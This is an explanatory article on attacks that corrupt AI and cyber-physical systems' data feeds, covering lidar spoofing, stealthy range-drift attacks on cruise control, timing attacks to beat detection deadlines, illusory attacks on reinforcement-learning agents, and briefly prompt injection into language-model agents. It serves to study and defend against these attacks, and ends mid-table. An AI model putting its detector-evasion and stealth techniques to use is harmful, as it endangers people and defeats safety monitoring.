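# How attackers corrupt an AI system's data so that it recognises danger too late

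## What the attack is and which failure it aims at

An attack on an AI system's data feeds makes the system act on a false picture of its surroundings. A data feed is any stream the system uses to track those surroundings, such as sensor readings, radio signals, logs or documents. The system computes a situation estimate from its feeds, which is a running description of the state of the world, and chooses its actions based on that estimate. Driver-assistance systems, drones, industrial alarm systems and software agents that read documents for their users work this way. An attacker who controls part of a feed can therefore change what the system does without changing its decision rules. The idea is older than today's AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces doctored inputs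 against spam filters to 2004 and the first poisoned training data to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures of computer worms.

Suppose a car's cruise controller keeps it 40 metres behind a truck on a motorway. An attacker falsifies the range readings, adding an error that grows by half a metre each second. The gap appears to widen, so the controller, working as designed, speeds the car up slightly to close it. The reading stays near 40 metres while the true gap shrinks to about 10 metres after a minute. At 30 metres a second, the car is then a third of a second behind the truck, which is less time than a driver needs to react if the truck brakes hard.

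### From the world to an action

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share one basic design. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, follows this design module by module. Sensors supply data to perception, which identifies nearby objects, and to localisation, which works out where the vehicle is. Self-driving cars add tracking, which matches each object from one frame to the next, and prediction, which extrapolates where the object is going. A planner then picks a path, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

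Cruise control is a short version of the same chain. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes systems in which a neural network estimates the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Some systems use only a camera. Others combine camera and radar data into one estimate (sensor fusion), usually with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the value expected from earlier ones. The planner computes several candidate speed profiles, the system selects the one with the lowest speed and risk, and a feedback controller sets the throttle or brake. The car moves and the sensors measure its new state, so an error in one set of readings changes the physical situation that the next set is supposed to describe.

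A correct decision rule does not protect against this attack. Let *x* be the true state of the world, *x̂* the situation estimate and *A* the decision rule. The rule is correct if, for every state *x*, the action *A*(*x*) is safe in *x*. But the vehicle has no access to *x*, so it carries out *A*(*x̂*), which is guaranteed to be safe only if the estimate is true. In the example, *A*(40 metres) means "hold this speed", which is safe at 40 metres and dangerous at 10. A more sophisticated rule doesn't help if it works from the same estimate. A true gap of 40 metres and a falsified one produce identical inputs, so any rule that has the vehicle drive normally in the first case does the same in the second. The designer has to find other evidence or accept more cautious driving even when the gap really is 40 metres.

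Zhang and colleagues argue that a disturbance at the sensor matters only if it persists through sensor fusion and the later modules and changes the vehicle's physical behaviour. A camera error may disappear when the fused estimate relies mostly on radar, and tracking can discard an object that appears in a single frame. A successful attack on one component therefore proves less than many attack papers imply.

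Zhou and colleagues tested the whole chain by altering camera frames in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance product with more than 10,000 active users, so that the cruise controller accelerated towards the vehicle ahead. In four high-risk driving scenarios, the attack succeeded every time when nothing intervened, and 82.6% of the time when the simulation included a driver's reactions and automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking offers less protection than it might seem to, because most such systems rely partly on the same estimate of the lead vehicle. The attacker in these trials knew the software in detail and could rewrite live camera frames, an ability the researchers obtained through a malicious software update. The results show what an attacker can do with such access but provide little evidence of how easily a criminal could get it.

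### Poisoning, coercion and spoofing

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from, or the stored record it later consults. Input coercion means controlling what a deployed system perceives, so that its own rules lead it to do what the attacker wants. One way to do this is spoofing, which means supplying a counterfeit signal that a receiver or sensor accepts as real. Another is to alter a genuine reading in software after it has left the sensor.

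"Input coercion" is not a settled term. Authors usually write about spoofing, false data injection or observation attacks, and they differ on what each term covers. In *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, Panoff, Dutta and colleagues note that newcomers often cannot tell "false data injection" from "spoofing". They therefore use "spoofing" for any attack that introduces false data, whatever the route, and "jamming" for one that denies service. The reference entry *Adversarial Attack* uses a term close to input coercion, "adversarial input", which it defines as a perturbation of a system's observations that makes it fail or takes it to a dangerous state, but this definition does not require the attacker to have chosen the outcome.

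A lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. In an example of spoofing in the strict sense from Panoff and colleagues, Petit and colleagues shone laser light of the same wavelength at a lidar, which changed the return times it recorded and produced fake walls 40 to 70 metres away. Spoofing and jamming can overlap. Shin and colleagues saturated a lidar so that it could not detect an area of up to one square metre. This method is jamming, but it also deceives the vehicle, because the road appears clear.

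NIST's taxonomy (current edition March 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The terms above only partly match its categories.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Place in NIST's taxonomy |
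|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning of training data | Some of the examples a model learns from | Data poisoning, through "training data control" |
| Data poisoning of a stored record | Documents that a deployed model retrieves | Indirect prompt injection, through "resource control" |
| Input coercion | The live inputs of a deployed model | Evasion, through "testing data control", where the input misleads a learned model |
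| Spoofing | The signal that reaches a sensor or receiver | No class of its own; evasion if it deceives a learned model |

The second row reflects a narrower use of "poisoning". For Vassilev and colleagues, a poisoning attack happens during training. When an attacker plants a false document in the library that a language model searches before it answers, they call the knowledge base poisoned but classify the attack as indirect prompt injection, which covers attacks through outside material that a model reads. The labels have changed recently. When NIST announced the previous edition in January 2024, it listed "abuse" as a major type of attack, meaning the insertion of incorrect information into a web page or document that an AI then absorbs. The 2025 index has no "abuse" class.

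Evasion fits input coercion only loosely. In the textbook case of evasion, a few stickers on a stop sign make a classifier misread it as a speed limit sign, while any person still recognises a stop sign. In the motorway example, the range readings are false but the model interprets them correctly, and an engineer looking at them would also conclude that the truck was 40 metres ahead. Training a model to resist doctored images does nothing to protect it from a false but plausible number. Some of these attacks also fall outside the taxonomy, which covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves the rest to conventional cybersecurity. For example, a counterfeit satellite signal that deceives an ordinary receiver involves no machine learning until some later module uses the position.

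### Missed danger and false alarm

NIST groups attacks by the property they break. An attack that makes the system detect a truck that isn't there and one that makes it miss a real truck both break integrity, meaning that the system produces outputs that suit the attacker. The direction of the error matters more for safety, so a small table separates the cases that way.

| | System reports "safe" | System reports "unsafe" |
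|---|---|---|
| **World is safe** | Correct: carry on | False alarm: brake for nothing |
| **World is unsafe** | Missed danger: carry on towards the harm | Correct: brake or steer away |

Attackers can aim at either error. Zhang and colleagues analyse a false alarm in which an attacker spoofs the lidar to fabricate a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard. Spoofing an object closer than five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors, so they consider it more feasible to create a moving phantom at medium range than one directly in front of the bumper. The attacker sustains the phantom over many frames, and the car's prediction module extrapolates its motion to a collision.

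The attack on OpenPilot and the slow falsification of range both belong in the lower left cell. Military planners worry about the same cell. A RAND report on the operational feasibility of stealthy attacks considers an adversary who forces false negatives on the US Defense Department's AI systems. Much of its analysis assumes that attackers know the target model fully and can feed it data directly, which the report calls a best case for them.

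A false alarm can hurt people, for instance when a car brakes sharply in fast traffic, but the action it triggers exposes the error. The driver feels the brakes, looks up and sees an empty road, and the log records an event that someone can investigate. When the system misses a danger, it takes no action that could expose the mistake. The car carries on, the display looks normal, and the lack of any incident seems to confirm the system's estimate. Meanwhile the true gap keeps shrinking, and fewer manoeuvres would still work. The last safe moment is the latest time at which some available action can avoid the harm, and correct information that arrives after it cannot prevent the crash.

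Designers often tell a system to slow down or hand over control when it detects trouble. This makes some false alarms tolerable, because they only cause a delay. It doesn't help when the system wrongly judges a situation safe, because that judgment never triggers the instruction. For these reasons the attacks of most interest are those that make a system report "safe" when conditions are unsafe, and false alarms matter mainly as a side effect of defending against them. False alarms can still lead to missed dangers, since a driver who has sat through several phantom braking events may switch the feature off.

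Using two values per axis is a simplification. A system can report danger but understate it, so that the car brakes too gently. This partial error belongs with missed danger because it also uses up the time in which a stronger response would have worked.

### Sudden jumps, slow drifts and honest faults

An attacker who wants the car to report 30 metres more than the true distance can add them all at once or gradually. If the sensor delivers 20 readings a second, a jump from 40 to 70 metres between two readings would mean the truck pulled away at 600 metres a second, which even a crude plausibility check would reject. Spreading the 30 metres over a minute adds only 2.5 centimetres per reading, which ordinary measurement noise can hide. Many alarms monitor the residual, the difference between a reading and the value the system predicted for it. A slow drift keeps each residual small while the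 total error grows.

Zhang and colleagues describe errors using attributes that capture this difference. "Continuity" is whether an error affects one frame or every frame, "intensity" is whether it stands out from benign faults, and "dynamic impact" is whether its value changes over time. A slow drift has high continuity, low intensity at first, and a changing value. Under their rules, an error must persist over several frames to corrupt tracking and appear reliably in every frame to corrupt prediction. Persistence therefore helps the attack succeed as well as concealing it.

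A slow attack requires uninterrupted control for as long as the drift takes. A short corruption can do as much harm if it comes when little safety margin is left. Zhou and colleagues used a hazard analysis to identify the driving situations in which a false estimate was most likely to end in a collision, and timed their attack to those situations. It caused 28.6 times as many hazards as random attacks.

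The same experiments give a rough measure of the difference between an attack and an accident. Sensors also go wrong through dirt, ageing or a loose connection, flaws that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. Such errors occur regardless of how much damage they would do at that moment, whereas an attacker chooses errors that occur when they would do the most. In the four scenarios without safety interventions, optimised image changes succeeded 142.9 times as often as random ones, which implies a success rate of about 0.7% for the random changes. When the driver and the emergency brake could intervene, they stopped all the random changes. A manufacturer who tests only with random faults could therefore get near-perfect results and still learn very little about how the system would handle a deliberate attack.

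Distinguishing an attack from a component failure is harder when using the data. Tantawy (2022), in *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security*, proposes two checks on the recorded history of a controlled system. The physical check tests whether the sensor readings follow from the controller's commands, given a model of the physical equipment. The controller check tests whether the commands follow from the readings, given the controller's algorithm. If both pass, the system is probably normal. If only the controller check fails, Tantawy infers an attack, and if only the physical check fails, he infers a component failure.

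Falsified readings fit that scheme badly. The cruise controller in the motorway example responds correctly to every number it receives, so the controller check passes. If the physical check fails, the diagnosis under the scheme is a broken sensor. But the physical check may also pass. Tantawy considers an attack that passes both checks very improbable, since it would take perfect knowledge of the system or a lucky coincidence. That seems too optimistic for a car in traffic. The car doesn't control the truck's speed and measures it only through the sensor under attack, so a slow drift in the readings matches some ordinary behaviour by the truck.

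Tantawy accepts that physical data alone may not distinguish an attack from a failure, and he recommends adding computer and network records, where an intruder typically leaves a trace. Those records would help against a malicious software update like the one used on OpenPilot. They would help much less against laser light that enters a lidar through its optics, because the sensor still works properly and sends well-formed messages over the network.

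## The last moment at which a danger can be avoided

A false reading does no harm if the system corrects it while it can still avoid the danger. Robotics has an exact concept for the point at which it no longer can. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles, so a robot can be in such a state well before it touches anything. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. It has not crashed yet, but its momentum will carry it into the wall whatever it does.

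LaValle notes that this region is about the same size as the obstacle at low speeds and becomes much larger as speed increases. For a car that can only brake, this happens because braking distance rises with the square of speed. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s, 33.3 metres from 20 m/s and 133 metres from 40 m/s.

The last safe moment is the latest time at which the true state of the world is still outside this region. It depends on which actions are available, so a car that can steer around an obstacle may have longer than one that can only brake. Because it does not depend on the system's estimate of the situation, a planned path based on an estimate corrupted by an attack can pass every check for inevitable collision states when the car can no longer avoid a collision. Fraichard and Asama apply their concept to robots with limited sensing, which must plan so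 that an unexpected obstacle never makes a collision unavoidable. Such a robot can allow for areas that its sensors do not cover, but it is much harder to allow for an area that they falsely report as empty.

If an attack starts at time *t*₀ and the last safe moment is *L*, the defence has to fit into the time between them:

detection delay + decision + human takeover (if any) + actuation ≤ *L* − *t*₀

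Detection delay is the time from the start of the attack to the alarm, and actuation time is how long the brakes or motors need to respond. If the two add up to more than the time between the start of the attack and the harm, the harm happens even though the alarm was correct.

### A car that brakes half a second late

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead. The brakes engage half a second after the controller signals them, then slow the car at 6 m/s². The car covers 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 43.3 metres to stop. The controller signals the brakes when the perceived gap falls to 50 metres, which leaves 6.7 metres to spare.

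An attacker now makes the feed overstate the gap by an error that starts at zero and grows by 2 metres each second. After *t* seconds the true gap is 200 − 20*t* metres and the perceived gap is 200 − 18*t*.

| Time | True gap | Perceived gap | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 m | 200 m | The attack begins |
| 7.50 s | 50.0 m | 65.0 m | A true reading would trigger braking |
| 7.83 s | 43.3 m | 59.0 m | Latest order to brake that would stop the car in time |
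| 8.33 s | 33.3 m | 50.0 m | Last safe moment for the brakes to take hold; the controller orders braking |
| 8.83 s | 23.3 m | 41.0 m | The brakes take hold |
| 10.34 s | 0 m | 20.7 m | The car hits the obstacle |

With 23.3 metres left for braking, *v*² = 20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3 = 120, so the car hits at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. At that moment the falsified feed still shows a gap of more than 20 metres.

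The controller happens to order braking exactly at the last safe moment, so the half-second delay makes the braking too late. To prevent the crash, an alarm that triggers the brakes directly would have to come within 7.83 seconds of the start of the attack. If the alarm instead hands control to a driver who needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the pedal, it must come by 5.83 seconds. At that point the perceived gap is 95 metres, almost twice the distance at which the controller would normally brake.

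A late alarm can still reduce the damage. If the order to brake goes out at 8 seconds, the car hits at 6.3 m/s rather than 11 m/s. The last safe moment comes later if the neighbouring lane is clear. Moving two metres sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds, so a swerve needs roughly 26 metres including the delay. A controller given the true gap at 8.33 seconds could still steer clear, but this one receives only an order to brake and a wrong distance.

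The attack can succeed with an error smaller than 2 metres per second. The designer left a margin of 6.7 metres, and any drift faster than about 0.85 metres per second uses that up before the controller brakes. Starting to brake at a perceived gap of 60 metres would defeat the original attack with 1.1 metres left. But an attacker who knew the new setting could choose a faster drift, and the car would brake earlier than necessary whenever the feed was accurate.

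### How briefly an attacker needs control

The attacker in this example falsifies the feed for more than ten seconds, but only a third of a second determines whether the car can avoid a collision. It runs from 7.50 seconds, when a true reading would trigger braking, to 7.83 seconds, when an order to brake would come too late. An attacker could leave every earlier reading unchanged and hold the perceived gap just above 50 metres until that interval had passed. At 20 readings a second, this takes about seven false readings. If the true readings returned a tenth of a second after the interval ended, the car would still crash at almost 5 m/s. An abrupt change is easier to notice than a slow drift, but it leaves very little time for an alarm to react.

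*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2019) works out the decisive interval for a simple mathematical model of an engine and its cooling system. The engine starts at 0 degrees. In each discrete time slot it warms by one degree, give or take 0.4, or cools at the same rate if the coolant is on. A controller reads the thermometer in every slot and turns on the coolant for five slots when the reading exceeds 10 degrees. After those five slots, an intrusion detector reads the same thermometer and raises an alarm if the reading is still above 10. The engine becomes unsafe after five consecutive slots above 9.9 degrees. The researchers proved that without an attack the engine never becomes unsafe and the alarm never sounds.

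Their attacker subtracts four degrees from each reading, starting in the first slot. The result depends on how long the attack lasts.

| Length of attack | Possible harm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 slots | None | None |
| 9 slots | Engine may be unsafe in slots 14 and 15 | None |
| *n* slots, 10 or more | Engine may be unsafe from slot 14 to slot *n* + 11 | At most two slots late, by the researchers' account |

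If the engine warms at its fastest, by 1.4 degrees per slot, cooling has to start in slot 9. The engine reaches 9.8 degrees in slot 8, when no cooling is due, and 11.2 degrees in slot 9, but the controller receives a false reading of about 7.2 and leaves the coolant off. The attack then ends. Cooling starts one slot late, in slot 10, when the engine is at 12.6 degrees. At the slowest cooling rate, the engine takes five more slots to fall below 9.9 degrees. It becomes unsafe in slot 14, five slots after the last false reading. When the detector reads the thermometer in slot 15, the engine has cooled to 9.6 degrees, so there is no alarm.

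Lanotte and colleagues also estimated how often this happens, using software that runs a model many times with random variation. The nine-slot attack left the engine unsafe in slot 14 with a probability of 0.62. The limit of "at most two slots late" can hold for an attack that ends soon after the tenth slot, but a longer attack can delay the alarm much further. The detector received the same false readings, so it raised no alarm while they continued. In an attack of 300 slots, the engine can therefore become unsafe in slot 14 and stay without an alarm until at least slot 301. Even after the attack ended, the probability of any alarm was only about 0.13, and Lanotte and colleagues acknowledge that most of the violations went undetected.

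The detector in this model is deliberately basic, and a better one would catch more, but the order of events does not depend on the detector's quality. The false readings only had to last until cooling was overdue. After that, the engine's physics caused the harm. Lanotte and colleagues call an attack "quick nasty" if it is short and its effects appear well after it ends, which gives the attacker time to cover their tracks. Such an attacker has to stay hidden only until it is too late to avoid the danger.

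The interval's length depends on the physical process. Lanotte and colleagues mention minutes to rupture a chemical reactor, hours to burn out a motor and days to destroy centrifuges. A detector that needs ten minutes of data could protect the centrifuges but be useless in a car.

### How long a system can stay safe under a hidden attack

When a system is too complicated to work through by hand, engineers use reachability analysis to calculate every state it could reach within a given time. They start with the set of states the system may be in now and apply one step of a mathematical model of its motion to the whole set, allowing for every disturbance they consider possible and every falsification the attacker could make without setting off the alarm. They then repeat the calculation on the resulting set. As long as the set contains no dangerous states, no attack within those assumptions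 can cause harm. The guaranteed safe time ends at the first step at which the set includes a dangerous state.

*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) proposed the reachable set as a measure of how much harm a sensor attack can do against a chosen detector. The detector limits how much an attacker can falsify at each step without being caught. In the braking example, if an alarm reliably and promptly caught any drift faster than 0.85 metres per second, a slower drift starting at 200 metres could not cause a crash. For a drift that starts at 400 metres, the limit falls to 0.37 metres per second because the error has longer to build up.

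In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) used this approach to derive a time limit. They assume a very strong attacker, who can alter every sensor reading and every command and may know exactly how the system behaves. The attacker can push the system off course and subtract the effect from the readings, so that they look statistically normal and no standard residual-based alarm can detect the attack. The physical limits of the motors and valves still restrict how far the system can move in each step, so the defender can calculate how long it will stay safe.

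The calculation uses a number *V* that measures how far the system has strayed from its normal operating point, scaled so that it starts at 1 or below. In each step under attack, *V* grows by at most a factor *γ*ₐ. In each normal step it shrinks at least to a fraction *γ* of its previous value. After *k* steps, of which *T*ₐ were under attack,

*V* ≤ max(1, *γ*^(*k* − *T*ₐ) × *γ*ₐ^(*T*ₐ))

Suppose that *γ*ₐ is 1.1, *γ* is 0.9 and the system becomes dangerous when *V* reaches 2. Seven steps of attack can raise *V* from 1 to 1.95 and an eighth could raise it to 2.14, so the guaranteed safe time is seven steps. The system then needs seven normal steps to bring *V* back below 1. These numbers leave out random noise. Griffioen and colleagues account for it separately, so their guarantee holds with a probability that the designer chooses. The designer then has to ensure that no hidden attack lasts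 longer than the safe time, for example by regularly reloading the control software from a trusted copy.

The limit is deliberately cautious. Exact reachable sets are hard to compute, so engineers use simpler shapes that contain them but also include some states the attacker could never bring about. The real system may therefore stay safe for longer than calculated. If the enlarged set contains no dangerous states, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. An overlap means that an attack may be possible, but does not prove that one exists.

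Both analyses use linear models, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that most physical systems are nonlinear, and extends the method to them. It also compares the reachable set with a map of the dangers around the system, since the same deviation is worse for a car surrounded by pedestrians than for one on an empty road. The paper calculates the risk in advance because signs of a hidden attack often appear too late for safety controls to prevent an accident. The calculation still needs an accurate model of the system and true information about where the dangers are, and that information may come from the feed under attack.

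### The detection deadline

An alarm designer needs a time limit that the system can calculate while running. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this limit the detection deadline, the time before which the system must detect an attack. They estimate it as the earliest time the system might enter an unsafe state. Their method finds the fastest rise and fall of each sensor's values in recorded data. During operation, it projects the current readings forward at those rates and takes the earliest time any of them could reach an unsafe value.

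The deadline depends on the situation. Akowuah and Kong compare a car 50 metres from an object with one 200 metres away. With the speed and brakes of the earlier example, the closer car must order braking within 0.33 seconds. The other car has 7.83 seconds, more than 23 times as long, although it is only four times as far away.

The detection deadline also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. If the definition covers only the collision itself, the car at 50 metres has 2.5 seconds until impact at constant speed, and an alarm after two seconds would meet the deadline but come too late to prevent the crash. To protect the car, the designer must count every inevitable collision state as unsafe and subtract the time needed to respond from the deadline.

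Akowuah and Kong use the deadline to adjust their detector. A sensitive setting detects attacks sooner but causes more false alarms, so they make the detector more sensitive only when the deadline is close. To test it, they inserted simulated attacks into about 2.5 hours of data from one passenger car. When an attack falsified the data gradually, detection took from 1.57 seconds at the most sensitive of seven settings to 2.56 seconds at the least sensitive. These figures are approximate, since a second experiment in the paper gives 1.8 seconds for the least sensitive setting. At 20 m/s, a car travels 31 to 51 metres during the delays measured in the first experiment. Such delays would be short enough to catch the ten-second attack on the braking car, but far too long to catch one confined to the decisive third of a second.

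Many detectors collect data over a fixed period and, as Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong note in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, can raise an alarm only when that period ends. Akowuah and Kong compared their detector with a fixed-period one, using a deadline five seconds after the start of the attack. The fixed-period detector recognised all six kinds of attack, but always after the deadline. It would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only whether it noticed the attacks. In *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a detector that varies its delay to meet a changing deadline, and tested it in simulators and on a small autonomous vehicle.

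Akowuah and Kong's estimate is vulnerable because it starts from the current sensor readings, which the attacker may control. At 7.50 seconds in the braking example, the car has 0.33 seconds left to order braking, but the perceived gap of 65 metres implies that it has 1.08 seconds. A detector that lowers its sensitivity when the deadline seems distant would then not be sensitive enough, so the false distance would delay both the brakes and the alarm. Akowuah and Kong assume that the attacker knows nothing about their detector, and they do not rule out that a stealthy attack could evade it. Their framework accepts a deadline estimated by any other method, so a designer could calculate it from a source that the attacker does not control.

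## What idealised decision models assume, and where real systems can be reached

Calculations of how long a system stays safe under attack include an attacker from the start. Most of the mathematics behind automated decisions does not. Its standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing world is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set *S* of states that the world can be in
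- a set *A* of actions
- a transition function *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- a reward *r* for each step
- a discount factor *γ*, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At each step the agent observes the state, its policy *π* selects an action, and the world moves to a new state. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train robots and game-playing programs, searches for that policy by trial and error.

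An agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) needs no situation estimate because it sees the true state. A partially observed MDP (POMDP) is closer to a car with sensors. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function *O*(*o* | *s*), which gives the probability of observation *o* when the true state is *s*. The agent works out how likely each state is from its past observations and actions, and these probabilities are its situation estimate.

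Both models assume that nobody tampers with the observations. A POMDP allows for even heavy noise, but the noise depends only on the true state, so errors occur at fixed rates.

Suppose one road in ten is blocked, and a sensor reports "clear" on 95% of clear roads and 5% of blocked ones. A single "clear" report lowers the probability of a blockage from 10% to about 0.6%, and three independent reports lower it to about 1 in 62,000. An attacker who forces three "clear" reports on a blocked road makes the agent just as confident. If the designer allows a 1% chance that someone is forcing the sensor to report "clear", the probability after three reports is about 1 in 760, more than 80 times as high. Further "clear" reports do not lower it, because an attacker would produce those too.

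Language-model agents have the same weakness. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a set of recorded agent runs in which text planted in the observation channel hijacks some of the agents. Genuine and malicious observations are strings in the same data field, so they can't be told apart by their origin.

### Foresight and forced choices

Philosophers use the trolley problem, in which every option harms someone, to study moral choice. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes the version for self-driving cars, in which a car is about to crash and no trajectory saves everyone. One reply is that a system with enough foresight never gets into such a position. A state counts as safe if some action leads to another safe state whatever disturbance occurs. A car that starts in a safe state and always takes such an action therefore stays in safe states. Forced choices between harms arise only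 outside those states, so the car never faces one.

*Disarming the Trolley Problem* makes the weaker and more practical claim that a car should estimate its own ability to handle surprises and adjust its driving so that forced choices become acceptably rare. LaCroix also considers such choices possible but rare, perhaps exceedingly so. He objects to using them to test whether a machine behaves ethically, because the answers usually come from surveys, which record what people prefer rather than what is right.

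The foresight argument works well against ordinary surprises, and it's a good reason to slow down in fog. Its first step fails when observations are false, because the car can only look for an action that is safe in the state it estimates from them. The car's estimate of its own abilities may come from the same corrupted data.

A car may follow a cautious rule that limits its speed so that it can always stop within the stretch of road it detects as clear. With the brakes of the car in the earlier example, 43.3 metres of clear road allow a speed of 20 m/s. If a falsified feed shows 100 clear metres, the same rule allows a dangerous 31.8 m/s. If the car then detects an obstacle 43.3 metres ahead, it still hits the obstacle at about 26 m/s, or 94 km/h.

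An attacker can also fabricate a dilemma. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* quotes a case from Nyholm and Smids in which a heavy truck swerves towards a car with five passengers. The car senses the truck's path and likely weight, and calculates that the passengers will die unless it swerves onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. Philosophers discussing such cases assume that the car's perception is correct. If an attacker has faked the truck, a car that swerves hits the pedestrian to avoid a collision that would never have happened. If the truck is real but an attacker hides it until the last safe moment has passed, the car is forced to choose whom to harm, and no planning based on its false estimate could have prevented this.

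A 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much depends on perception even without an attacker. According to LaCroix, a self-driving vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street, after apparently alternating between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. Designers can prepare a system for deception only if they include false data among the surprises they plan for.

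### Adding an adversary to the model

The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds an attacker who controls what the agent sees. At each step the attacker looks at the true state *s* and shows the agent a false state *ŝ*, chosen from a permitted set around *s*. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) uses the common rule that no coordinate of the state may change by more than a budget *ε*. The true state still evolves as before, so an attacker who adds faint noise to a robot's camera image does not move the object the robot is trying to grasp.

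If the victim's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging sequence of false states is itself a Markov decision process (MDP). *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for attacks on observations, states, actions and rewards. An attacker can therefore plan with the same methods that designers use.

The victim's problem is harder. As *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) notes, several researchers have recognised that false observations leave the victim with a partially observed world. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) proved in *Illusory Attacks* that, for any fixed attacker, the victim's problem can be written as a POMDP whose observation function includes the attacker. But an attacker with a long memory can make each false report depend on everything that has happened, so the number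 of states to consider can grow without limit. Finding the best policy is then intractable even for a victim who knows the attacker's strategy.

A budget is also a poor measure of stealth, because it limits each false observation separately, whether or not the observations are consistent with one another. Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example from CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. Under a standard attack, the cart appears to jump across the screen, which the simulated physics does not allow. When an attacker slowly falsifies a truck's distance, by contrast, the error grows to 30 metres, far beyond any small budget, yet each reading follows plausibly from the one before.

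Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit how much the victim's whole history of observations and actions differs statistically from a normal one. A victim that looks only at this history can check three things: that each observation is a possible state, that each follows from the last with the right probability, and that older observations add no information about what comes next. If an attack passes all three tests exactly, the observations are indistinguishable from normal ones, but the true states can still be entirely different. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

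The attacker runs a simulation, choosing a false starting state with the same probabilities as real ones. After each of the victim's actions, it calculates what that action would have done in the false state and shows the victim the result. The victim sees its actions have their usual effects while the real system enters different states. In CartPole, the observations show a balanced pole as the real one falls. The attack resembles thieves in films showing a guard recorded security footage, except that the simulation responds to the victim's actions.

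Some environments do not allow a perfect attack, as the 2022 version of the paper proves. The attacker can then accept a small difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*h*) is the probability of history *h* without an attack and *Q*(*h*) its probability with one, then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*h*) log(*P*(*h*) / *Q*(*h*))

where the sum runs over all histories. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An *ε*-illusory attack makes the victim's return as low as possible while keeping the divergence at or below *ε*, which here limits statistical difference and not the size of a change. The training algorithm penalises divergence and raises the penalty whenever the attack exceeds the limit.

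*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) explains why it uses the KL divergence to measure stealth. The best possible detector compares how likely the data are with and without an attack, but its error rates are usually hard to calculate, and the KL divergence is easier to work with. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 (with natural logarithms) means that no detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points. The same paper warns that the KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over a finite period, and a car approaching its last safe moment has only a finite period in which to detect an attack.

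### A worked example with two states

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step MDP to show that an attack does less damage when it must be undetectable. The first state occurs with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, and the agent earns a reward for choosing the action that suits the state. Its average return is 1 without an attack, 0 under an ordinary attack and 1/6 under an undetectable one. If a wrong choice earns nothing, these returns imply a reward of 2 for a correct choice in the first state and 1/2 in the second (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1).

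The ordinary attacker always reports the wrong state, so the agent always chooses wrongly. But the agent then sees the first state in 2/3 of episodes instead of 1/3, so counting how often each state appears over many episodes exposes the attack.

To stay undetectable, the attacker has to report the first state exactly 1/3 of the time. It reports "second" whenever the true state is the first, and reports "first" half the time when the true state is the second. "First" then appears with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The agent is right only when the true state is the second and the attacker reports it truthfully, which earns 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

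This calculation assumes an agent that believes every report. An agent that knew the attacker's strategy could do much better. Against the ordinary attack, it would reverse every report and recover the full return of 1. Under the undetectable attack, a report of "first" always means the true state is the second, but after a report of "second" both states are equally likely, so the agent should bet on the first, which is more valuable. It then earns 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 5/6.

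An attacker who expects an informed victim can do more harm with reports that are independent of the true state, such as reporting "first" at random 1/3 of the time.

| Attack | Return if the agent believes the reports | Return if it knows the strategy | Reports occur at normal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
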